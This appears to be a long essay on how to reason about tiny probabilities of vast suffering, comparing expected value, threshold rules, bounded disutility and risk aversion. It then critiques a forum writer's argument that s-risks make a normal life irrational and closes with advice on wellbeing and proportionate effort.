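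But Russell links the two worse gambles with an extra coin. If it lands heads, the local gamble creates one life and the distant one creates twice as many as the better gamble would have, minus one. If it lands tails, the two numbers are swapped. Each gamble still has the right odds. When the better gamble would create 8 lives in each place, the worse gambles create 1 and 15, so both pairs create 16 in total. The totals match however the coins land, so the supposedly better pair is no better. If the number of happy lives is all that matters, the principle contradicts stochastic dominance.

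The argument for fanaticism requires the principle only for gambles with a finite number of outcomes, where it causes no contradiction. But Russell doubts that anyone has a reason to accept the restricted principle that isn't also a reason to accept the general one. Wilkinson's argument has a similar weakness. Combined with stochastic dominance, the general principle that one should not ignore a conclusion one is certain to reach later implies that fanaticism is false. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is false, and thinks every consistent view on it is strange.

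One of his examples suggests that people could be fanatical about harms without being fanatical about benefits. It gives a world with n happy lives a value of −2^(−n), so the value rises from −1 to −1/2 to −1/4 but never reaches zero. Each extra life adds half as much as the one before, so a tiny chance of a huge happy population can't justify a large sacrifice. If extra lives in ancient Egypt should make no difference to how we rank gambles today, the same formula must also apply to unhappy lives, which count as negative values of n. One unhappy life gives a value of −2, two give −4, and twenty give about −1 million. The value has no lower limit, so a tiny chance of enough misery can outweigh any certain harm.

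Fanaticism also extends to infinite stakes. If a tiny chance of a long enough torment is worse than a certain year, the same chance of endless torment must be at least as bad. A fanatical person must therefore put any chance of endless torment, however small, ahead of every finite harm. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. Because they can never quite rule it out, they spend almost everything they have looking for it instead of building a utopia. Descendants who reasoned the same way about infinite suffering could use up their resources guarding against it, even though they were nearly certain it was impossible.

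### What other rules would have the foundation do

The table compares expected value with four alternatives. The threshold of one in a million, the limit on disutility and the amount of uncertainty in the fourth row are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Risk of 1 in 100 | Risk of 1 in 10 million | Risk of 1 in 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Remove the risk | Remove the risk | Remove the risk |
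| Ignore probabilities below one in a million | Remove the risk | Spare the million | Spare the million |
| Limit total disutility to 10^12 units | Remove the risk | Spare the million | Spare the million |
| Do only what stochastic dominance requires, given great uncertainty about suffering elsewhere | Remove the risk | Remove the risk | Either |
| Give extra weight to bad outcomes | Remove the risk | Remove the risk | Remove the risk |

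### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest threshold rule is to drop every outcome whose probability is below some value t and calculate expected value from the rest. The idea is at least three centuries old. Beckstead and Thomas quote a 1714 letter in which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero".

This rule fails because anyone can divide an outcome into less probable ones. The foundation might divide its 1-in-100 risk into 100,000 equally likely versions, one for each day the suffering might start. Each version has a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is below the threshold of one in a million, so the foundation would ignore them all, even though the total risk is still 1 in 100.

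Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. The foundation ranks all outcomes from best to worst and disregards a terrible one only if the chance of that outcome or anything worse is below t. It does the same with unusually good outcomes, and uses the disregarded outcomes only to break ties. Dividing a risk into 100,000 versions no longer matters, because their combined probability is still 1 in 100.

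But the exact position of the threshold now matters far too much. The foundation would accept a risk of 10^80 victims just below the threshold to avoid a risk of one victim just above it, even if the two probabilities differed by a trillionth of a per cent. Tail discounting also allows gambles that look almost as fanatical. With the threshold at one in a million, a risk with a probability of 1.1 in a million can outweigh any certain harm if the stakes are high enough.

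A threshold also causes trouble when many people can each do a little. Suppose a million people can each lower the probability of a hellish future by 10^-8. Together they can lower it by a full percentage point, but if each of them ignores effects below one in a million, nobody does anything. In the doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) calls such conflicts "each-we dilemmas" and considers judging people's efforts together. That would solve this case, but someone has to decide who belongs to the group. If each person can lower a risk by only 10^-20, a group of 10^14 people would reach the threshold, so a broad enough definition of the group would bring back the risks the threshold was meant to exclude.

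Ignoring small probabilities can also lead people to make plans they will regret. For example, a woman might know she has a 1-in-20 chance of having to work with a chemical that would then have a one-in-500,000 chance of killing her. Protection costs $1 now or $100 later. Her overall risk is now one in 10 million, which she ignores, so she doesn't buy it. If she does have to work with the chemical, her risk rises to one in 500,000, which she doesn't ignore, so she pays $100. On average, she spends $5 on protection that she could have had for $1. Kosonen also discusses money pumps, which are more elaborate series of trades that are certain to leave a person worse off, and considers one of them a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities.

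### Limiting how bad things can get

Instead of ignoring small probabilities, someone could put a limit on disutility. A simple formula for the disutility of n victims is

D(n) = n ÷ (1 + n/M),

where M is the limit. While n is much smaller than M, each victim counts for almost exactly one unit. When n is much larger, the total stays just below M. With M at 10^12, the foundation's million people count for almost a million units, and the 10^30 possible victims for almost 10^12. A 1-in-100 risk to them then has an expected disutility of 10^10, so it comes first. At 1 in 10 million, the figure is only 100,000, and sparing the million is better.

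The drawback of this rule is that once there are enough victims, further ones hardly count. Doubling the number of people in torment from 10^18 adds about 500,000 units, so the second quintillion victims together count for no more than the first half-million. For the same reason, following the rule leads to reckless gambles when every option is terrible. A certain harm to 10^12 people counts for half the limit, and a 49 per cent chance of 10^30 victims counts for slightly less. The foundation would have to choose the gamble, even though losing it would mean a quintillion times as many victims. Beckstead and Thomas think that taking such risks with very bad outcomes is especially implausible. They are also sceptical of the limit, since additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad.

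The limit also makes the value of helping people on Earth depend on suffering elsewhere. If 10^18 beings are already in torment in distant galaxies, the total is so close to the limit that preventing a million more cases on Earth is worth only a millionth of a unit. In an otherwise empty universe, preventing a single case would be worth a whole unit. So if the foundation thinks there is one chance in a million that the rest of the universe is empty, helping one person in that unlikely scenario is worth about as much as helping a million people in the likely one. A limit meant to stop tiny probabilities from controlling decisions can therefore let them do so in another way.

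Moral uncertainty may remove the limit. If someone averages the value of an outcome across moral theories, giving each a positive weight, the average has no limit unless every theory has one. Suppose the foundation gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to the limited formula and 0.1 per cent to a simple count of victims. For the risk of 1 in 10^20, the simple count gives 10^10 expected victims, and a thousandth of that is 10 million. This exceeds the million units at stake in the other choice, so removing the risk comes first again. Beckstead and Thomas treat this result partly as an objection to averaging across theories. One alternative they mention is to follow the theory one finds most likely. A moral parliament would also prevent a theory with little support from determining the choice.

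### Changing the probability before using it

The economist Robin Hanson suggested keeping the expected-value rule and questioning the probability. If a world contains 10^30 people, they can't all control what happens to everyone else. So before looking at any evidence about her own position, a person should think it extremely unlikely that everyone's fate depends on her. Kosonen describes this as a penalty proportional to the number of people. If someone would give probability p to having such influence over one other person, she should give p/n to having it over n people. The probability then falls just fast enough that a mugger gains nothing by naming more victims.

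The penalty applies to the starting probability, before any evidence is considered. With 10^30 potential victims, the foundation might start from a probability of 1 in 10^30 that its decision settles their fate. An observation that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds. It would take about 93 such independent observations to raise the probability to 1 in 100, about 76 to reach 1 in 10 million and about 33 to reach 1 in 10^20. Once the probability reflects both the penalty and the evidence, the foundation should use expected value as usual, even if the probability is 1 in 10^20.

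The penalty may be too strong, though. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that the foundation's staff are victims of a fraud that would look exactly like the real thing. No evidence could then raise the odds by a factor of more than about a billion, which would leave the probability near 1 in 10^21. But if humanity spreads through space, people in some early generation will have had great influence over vast numbers of others, and the penalty would have led them to dismiss it. The penalty is also weaker when the threat is a very long torment for one person. Kosonen makes this point about a mugger who promises to prolong the buyer's own life, since having great control over one's own future is much less surprising than controlling the fate of 10^30 strangers.

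Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued for treating estimates of how much good a project does like measurements that contain error. The less reliable the estimate, the more we should rely on what we already know about similar projects. When everything follows a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

(s²X + e²m) ÷ (s² + e²),

where X is the original estimate, e is its typical error, m is the average for similar projects and s is how much those projects typically differ from the average. Let m and s both be 1. If a careful study finds that a project does 10 units of good, with a typical error of 1, the adjusted figure is 5.5. If the same 10 comes from a guess with a typical error of 10, it is about 1.09. A guess of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 gives about 1.001, so a bigger claim resting on equally vague evidence is even less impressive.

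This captures the reasonable suspicion that a calculation full of guesses deserves less trust than an ordinary project with a good record. In the foundation's case, the three estimates of the value of removing the risk range from 10^4 to 10^22 times the value of sparing the million. If each estimate could be off by as much as its own size, all three shrink to about 1, and the enormous stakes give the foundation almost no reason to prefer removing the risk.

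But even with an error of only 1 per cent, the formula would heavily discount very large estimates. The bell curve puts the probability that a project is even forty times as good as the average below 1 in 10^300, so the formula treats any higher estimate as almost certainly a mistake. A curve that allows for a few projects with vast effects would discount large estimates less. How much the foundation should shrink its estimates therefore depends on how common such projects are, which is part of the disagreement about s-risks.

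### What uncertainty about everything else requires

Stochastic dominance doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold or a limit on disutility. On its own it decides few choices, because most gambles could turn out either better or worse than the safe alternative. But uncertainty about the rest of the world can make the principle much more demanding. Kosonen gives a detailed example with happy lives, and the same reasoning applies to miserable ones.

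The choice is between one miserable life for certain and a 20 per cent chance of six. Neither option is worse by stochastic dominance, because the gamble raises the chance of six miserable lives but also the chance of none. Now suppose that a distant planet will contain no miserable lives if the gamble goes wrong. If it goes well, the planet will contain one to five, and each of those numbers has an overall chance of 16 per cent. The table shows the chance that the total number of miserable lives will be at least the number at the top.

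| Miserable lives in total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With one certain miserable life here | 100% | 80% | 64% | 48% | 32% | 16% |
| With the gamble here | 100% | 84% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 20% |

The gamble is now worse at every number above one, so anyone who accepts stochastic dominance should choose the certain miserable life, whatever she thinks about risk.

The planet in this example is unrealistic because its future depends on the outcome of the gamble. The philosopher Christian Tarsney showed that background uncertainty can have the same effect without any such link, if it is wide enough and leaves enough room for extreme outcomes. Suppose the foundation's uncertainty about suffering elsewhere follows a double exponential curve of width b, which is like a bell curve with longer tails. When the possible harm is much larger than b, stochastic dominance requires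 the foundation to remove a risk, even if doing so means c more victims for certain, as long as the probability of the harm is at least about c/b. If c is a million, b must be at least about 10^8 for a risk of 1 in 100, 10^13 for 1 in 10 million and 10^26 for 1 in 10^20. The comparison of rules above used a width of 10^15, so the foundation had to remove the first two risks but not the third.

This comes close to what many people want from a rule. It follows expected value for moderate risks and doesn't require anyone to act on extremely small ones, but it doesn't forbid acting on them either. As Russell points out, Tarsney's view implies that accepting and refusing a fanatical gamble are incomparable, so a person who gives a mugger everything she owns makes no mistake. The advice also depends on how much the foundation knows about distant galaxies. If it knew everything about them, it would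 be allowed to do nothing about even a 99 per cent chance of 10^30 victims, because there would still be a 1 per cent chance that nobody suffered.

### Risk aversion

Caution is a reason to guard against even a tiny chance of something terrible, although cautious people often decline to gamble on tiny chances of something good.

Philosophers usually model this with risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by Lara Buchak. For a gamble with one bad and one good outcome, the formula is

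bad + r(p) × (good − bad),

where p is the probability of the good outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is p², the good outcome gets less weight than its probability and the bad one gets more.

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) gives an example in which a civilisation has a 70 per cent chance of becoming a utopia worth +100 and a 30 per cent chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is −100 + 0.7 × 200 = +40. If risk aversion is modelled by r(p) = p², the 0.7 becomes 0.49, and the risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2. Someone this averse to risk would rate extinction slightly higher than survival, even if she agreed with everyone else about the probabilities and the value of each future.

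In the foundation's case, the bad outcome is very unlikely. If its probability is q, its weight is 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², which is almost exactly 2q when q is small. A risk of 1 in 10 million counts like a risk of 2 in 10 million, and a risk of 1 in 10^20 like 2 in 10^20. This degree of risk aversion about doubles the case for removing a tiny risk. It doesn't defend against a mugger who makes threats, but it doesn't strengthen his argument much, since he could get the same effect by doubling the number of victims.

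But tiny chances of something good get far less weight than their probability. A one-in-10-million chance of a wonderful outcome gets a weight of only 1 in 10^14. Pettigrew (2022) uses this difference in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* to challenge people who give priority to the distant future. In his model, a long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a value of 10^19. A long miserable future has a probability of 1 in 10 million and a value of −10^19. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1 per cent and is worth very little. The remaining probability goes to a mediocre or shorter future worth 10^11.

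He uses a milder function, r(p) = p^1.5. Someone with this attitude would rather be sure of seeing 36 new bird species than have a 50 per cent chance of seeing 100 and a 50 per cent chance of seeing none, even if every new species gives her equal pleasure. The table shows roughly how much each future adds to the total, in trillions of units.

| Future | Contribution to expected value | Contribution to risk-weighted value |
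|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | +100 | +0.32 |
| Mediocre or shorter | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Long and miserable | −1 | −1.5 |
| Total | About +99 | About −1.1 |

Moderate risk aversion is enough to make a future otherwise judged very valuable count as worse than no future, mainly because it cuts the weight given to the unlikely happy future to about a three-hundredth. If the happy future were about three times as valuable and everything else stayed the same, preventing extinction would again be the better choice, so the result is sensitive to guesses about value that nobody can check.

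Pettigrew also suggests that the conclusion might apply to people who are not risk-averse. He imagines a climber who is roped to seven others and must decide for the group whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight are cautious enough to prefer turning back, and Pettigrew thinks the climber should choose to turn back even though the other five would go on. If decisions that might harm other people should give extra weight to the cautious among them, then decisions about humanity's future should be cautious.

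His stated aim is to make people think more carefully about the role of risk in moral decisions, and he does not offer any of this as advice. He writes that he doesn't know what conclusion to draw, and that he hopes readers will neither redirect their donations nor reject effective altruism because of the argument. Many people will think it shows that one of its premises is wrong, such as the premise that pleasure and pain can be added up across billions of years.

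Kowalczyk and Venkatesh dispute each part of the argument. They think the climbing case is better explained by a rule that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent, which doesn't require her to adopt anyone else's attitude to risk. If people had to adopt others' attitudes to risk when choosing for them, it would also seem wrong to give somebody a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since that person might be cautious. Pettigrew avoids that result by limiting his principle to choices that might cause harm, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find it more natural to appeal to harm directly.

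They also argue that we can't simply adopt the attitudes of future people, because our choices affect who those people will be. Suppose a woman could have a child now, who would grow up cautious and have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or she could wait and have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and would certainly have a fairly good life. Either choice is wrong by the attitude of the child she has, because a cautious person would favour waiting and a person who loves risk would favour the gamble of having a child now.

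In their most practical reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept risk aversion but deny that it supports hastening extinction. A person who fears a long miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to achieve a given reduction in the chance of misery by making good or middling futures more likely than by making extinction more likely. They add that people would not die out voluntarily, so attempts to end humanity would involve violence and could leave the survivors in the kind of future that the risk-averse person wanted to avoid.

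They also show that avoiding risk and preventing suffering are different aims. They imagine two planets with a 70 per cent chance of both becoming utopias and a 30 per cent chance of both becoming dystopias. A risk-averse civilisation on one of them has decided to end itself. It can do so now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. With r(p) = p², letting the other planet take its chances is worth −2, so the civilisation would rather prevent that gamble. But waiting for the chance to do so is worth −15.5, which is worse than ending itself now. Waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. Someone whose main concern was to prevent great suffering would have a reason to wait.

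## What the argument can ask of one person

A foundation deciding how to spend its money can stay fairly detached about tiny probabilities and enormous harms. The forum writer behind the four-step argument was worried about how to live. Having concluded that preventing worse-than-death scenarios comes first, the writer drew out what this means for an individual:

1. A person in such a scenario would do anything to escape it.
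2. So we should do anything to prevent it.
3. No good outcome can change this, because no state is so good that a person would do anything to keep it.
4. So it is irrational to go on living a normal life.

The writer took the last step literally and concluded that someone who accepted it would do anything to get money for AI safety, and would have to sleep exactly nine hours a day in case thinking more clearly helped them find some new way to prevent the worst. When commenters advised a more relaxed attitude, the writer replied that they would love to drop the subject but that it seemed irrational to do so.

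The post also names suicide as a response. That inference fails because suicide is a certain and total loss, while its effect on a speculative probability is unknown. It also ends any help the person could have given to anyone. If thoughts like these distress you, it can help to talk to someone you trust, a doctor or a crisis line.

### From "would do anything" to "should do anything"

One commenter called the move from the first step to the second a leap of logic, because people can strongly prefer an outcome without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. By definition, a person in a worse-than-death scenario would rather permanently stop experiencing anything than have the scenario continue. But we can't infer from this preference what else she would sacrifice. She might, for example, refuse to escape if two strangers had to take her place.

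Another commenter said that people usually won't do "anything" if it includes highly unethical acts. The writer answered that working on AI safety harms nobody and would benefit many people. That is a fair defence of AI safety work, but with it the writer gives up the original claim, because "anything harmless" is a much smaller demand than "anything".

The second step also replaces certain torment with a small chance of it. Most people would give up everything they own to avoid certain death tomorrow, yet they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. How much it makes sense to give up depends on how far the sacrifice lowers the risk. The sacrifice required becomes unlimited only if the harm counts as infinitely bad, or if a person accepts fanaticism and the supposed harm keeps growing.

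The agony of the person in the scenario doesn't settle the question either. People under torture confess to crimes they didn't commit and betray their friends, and we don't hold them to it afterwards. The first commenter said that someone in an extreme situation may be reacting irrationally, and that the rest of us don't have to adopt the reaction.

In *Compassionate Purpose*, Magnus Vinding uses the Golden Rule to give a better reason to listen to people in agony. If we were in unbearable pain and couldn't relieve it ourselves, we would urgently want others to help, so we should help people in that position. This makes their desperation good evidence of how bad their suffering is. But it doesn't justify doing everything they want. A man with a kidney stone may want the ambulance to drive through a crowd, and the driver should still go around. Many people are also in agony at any one time,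 and nobody can give everything to each of them. Vinding concludes only that reducing extreme suffering deserves at least a significant fraction of our resources.

The writer also replied that ignoring a future self who would do anything to stop the torment feels like a betrayal. But she has many possible future selves. If the chance of torment is one in a million, then in the other 999,999 cases she grows older in a more ordinary way and would be glad to have kept her friends and saved for retirement. Caring about her future means caring about all of these selves in proportion to how likely they are.

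### Could any good state matter as much as the worst one?

The third step compares what people would do to end the worst state with what they would do to prolong the best. The writer couldn't think of a state so good that someone in it wouldn't care that it was certain to kill them.

This test measures urgency, which is different from value. Pain evolved to make an animal drop everything and get away, whereas contentment requires no urgent action. We should therefore expect people to be more desperate to escape agony than to prolong bliss, even if the two were equally far from neutral. Some parents would also die to give their child a long and happy life, so a good outcome can be worth a great deal to someone, though here the happiness is the child's rather than the parent's.

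Vinding argues for the asymmetry without relying on what people would do. He sees a grave problem when someone is in agony instead of an untroubled state, but no problem at all when someone is untroubled instead of intensely joyful. He thinks it reasonable to conclude that no amount of joy elsewhere could outweigh a person being burned alive. This is a version of the view, described earlier, that happiness cannot offset some kinds of suffering, and the same objections apply.

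To establish the writer's claim, someone would have to ask people who had known both extremes to compare them in a calm moment. Those people would have to agree that no length of the best state could make up for even a short spell of the worst. The surveys described earlier suggest that they would disagree. Someone would also have to give a reason to think the same holds for other kinds of minds, because the writer limited the claim to "our current human form" and a distant future might contain minds capable of much greater pleasure than ours.

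How long the pain lasts matters too. In the debate around *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, a forum essay from March 2026, one participant accepts that excruciating pain is very different from annoying pain, but denies that this makes even the briefest moment of excruciating pain much worse.

If the claim were proven, we would know which outcomes to prevent first, but living a normal life would not become irrational. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most views that give priority to suffering also give moral weight to other things. Even someone who cared only about preventing suffering would need sleep, food and friends to be of any use.

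### Fear for oneself and concern for others

The forum post mixes a self-interested argument, based on the reader's fear of becoming a victim, with an altruistic one, based on the number of people or minds that might suffer. They need different evidence, because the first depends on the reader's own chance of being a victim and the second on what her efforts would change for everyone.

In an earlier example with invented numbers, 1,000 people together lowered the chance of a hellish future by 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million each. The table shows what one of those workers achieves over her career, depending on who the victims would be.

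| Who would suffer | Fall in her own chance of torment | Expected number of victims she spares |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion people alive | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| One in ten of them, at random | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| A trillion new digital minds | None, unless one of them counts as her | 100,000 |

In the first row, her whole career lowers her own risk of torment by about the chance of dying on a drive of ten or twenty miles. If she thinks torment is a thousand times as bad as death, that protects her about as much as removing a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, roughly the average American's yearly risk of dying on the roads. Hardly anyone would change careers to avoid that. If she thinks torment is a million times as bad, the equivalent chance of death is one in ten, and self-interest would justify a great deal of effort. The self-interested version of the argument therefore depends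 on a multiplier that nobody can check. She also gets nearly all her protection from the other 999 workers, whether or not she joins them. One commenter told the writer that a purely selfish person would probably do best to ignore the far future and live comfortably.

The third row raises the question of what makes a future mind the same person as someone alive now. Some forum writers worry that an AI might build a copy of them from their records and make it suffer. If being the same person requires a continuous body or stream of experience, the copy would be someone else. Its suffering would matter as much as any stranger's, but fear for oneself would be misplaced. If a close enough copy is the same person, then happy copies would be that person too, and nobody has grounds to say which kind would be more common. Vinding mentions a more radical view, that other sentient beings are essentially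 different versions of you. On that view, self-interest and altruism coincide, and you have no special reason to worry about a copy of yourself.

The altruistic figures are much more impressive. Sparing 800 people from torment would be a great achievement for one career, and anyone who believed the figure and was good at the work would have a strong reason to do it. But the expected number of people spared is smaller if her work has less effect on the risk. Someone who lowers the chance by only 1 in 10 billion spares fewer than one victim in expectation, and might do more good elsewhere. If her work is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, the expected number is zero, however many victims there might be.

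### Why total devotion works badly

Philosophers criticised moral theories as too demanding long before anyone wrote about s-risks. Bernard Williams argued that a person who must always bring about the best outcome loses touch with the projects and convictions that make her life her own. In *Room for Other Things*, an essay for people who find effective altruism overwhelming, Gloor (2015) says that the objection did not impress him at first because helping others was already his chosen project. He had forgotten that altruism might feel like a threat to people with other commitments. He recommends treating it as a goal that someone can choose alongside others.

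One reader complained that Gloor was looking for excuses to care about other things. But Gloor also argues that even a person with no other goal should avoid sacrifices that would leave her unable to keep working. Suppose one woman gives $6,000 a year to research on s-risks for forty years, for a total of $240,000. Another gives up every comfort to donate $30,000 a year. She would need eight years to match the first woman, and if misery makes her stop after three, she will have given $90,000.

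Vinding warns that people who neglect themselves for an altruistic purpose may burn out, and that stress can lead them to act in ways that harm others. He calls harsh self-criticism a key predictor of burnout among altruists. In a shorter essay on why happiness matters to people who prioritize reducing suffering, he adds that a visibly miserable group discourages others from joining. A commenter on the forum post similarly advised the writer to make these problems a life's work if they seemed important enough, but as part of a good life overall.

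The rule about nine hours' sleep is also too exact. Vinding uses sleep as an example of something with a healthy range, where being inside the range matters far more than the exact amount. He thinks most decisions about doing good are like this, and that people who try to optimise every one waste time they could spend on the work.

### What dwelling on the subject does to people

Some people who come across these scenarios find it hard to think about anything else. One wrote on a forum that their life had been turned upside down for over a month. Another, in *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, described being paralysed by fear of AI catastrophe in general, and struggling to save money or look for a job they would like. Both people wrote because they were in distress, so their accounts can't show how common such reactions are. But neither person's fear was making anyone safer, and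 the second was missing out on savings and a job that would have been worth having in any future.

Someone replying to the first writer pointed out that the body reacts to the idea of immense suffering as though it were a threat in the room. The heart speeds up and the muscles tense, which helps with running away but not with judging a probability. They suggested breathing slowly and taking a break from whatever sets off the anxiety. Vinding similarly compares a recurring worry to a ringing phone, which a person can notice without picking up.

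Vinding also distinguishes feeling other people's pain from wanting to relieve it. He reports a study in which empathy training made people feel worse when they saw suffering, and later compassion training reversed the effect. Other studies he cites found that compassion training makes people more likely to help. None of these studies tested people working on s-risks, whose victims are hypothetical, but they suggest that a researcher doesn't have to imagine the torment vividly to care about preventing it. Much of the work doesn't require imagining it anyway, such as using game theory to study how two AI systems might reach a bargain.

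CREST's *Doing emotionally demanding research*, a guide for researchers who handle first-hand accounts of trauma, recommends trying less intense topics first and says it is fine for researchers to decide that the work isn't for them. It also asks whether they would lose motivation if their output were purely theoretical. That question matters for newcomers to s-risks, because they may never find out whether their work prevented anything.

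People who have worked on AI risk for years cope in different ways. Yudkowsky writes in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* that he copes by having "a great distaste for drama, and remembering that it's not about me", though he doubts that this will help others. The therapist Hannah Boettcher says in 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* that people who care about several things and have limited resources have no fully satisfactory choice, and that accepting this hurts. She recommends self-compassion, which here means admitting that the trade-off is painful without treating it as a personal failure.

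### What a proportionate effort looks like

Most people who take s-risks seriously will never research them full time, partly because there are so few jobs. Giving money is easier. The two main groups plan to spend a combined total of roughly $2.2 million a year, so a donor who gives $6,000 covers about a quarter of one per cent of that. This is a large share for one household, but nearly all the funding still has to come from others. Gloor suggests deciding on a yearly amount in advance, so that the donor doesn't have to weigh every purchase against the suffering the money could have prevented. Someone who also cares about another charity can split that amount between the charity and s-risk work.

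Someone who might be good at research can try a small project before leaving a job or degree. Vinding advises people who are very uncertain to stay healthy, build skills that would be useful in many fields and avoid irreversible decisions. This advice suits s-risks particularly well because a few years of research could change which projects look helpful. Others can support the work, for example by running an organisation's accounts or checking a researcher's arguments.

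*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* recommends reducing s-risks indirectly, through proxy goals that people can work on. Vinding's examples include building a healthy community and adding to what we know. Such goals also give people something to finish, so a researcher can write her paper and then rest, even though she can't tell whether she has made a hellish future less likely this month.
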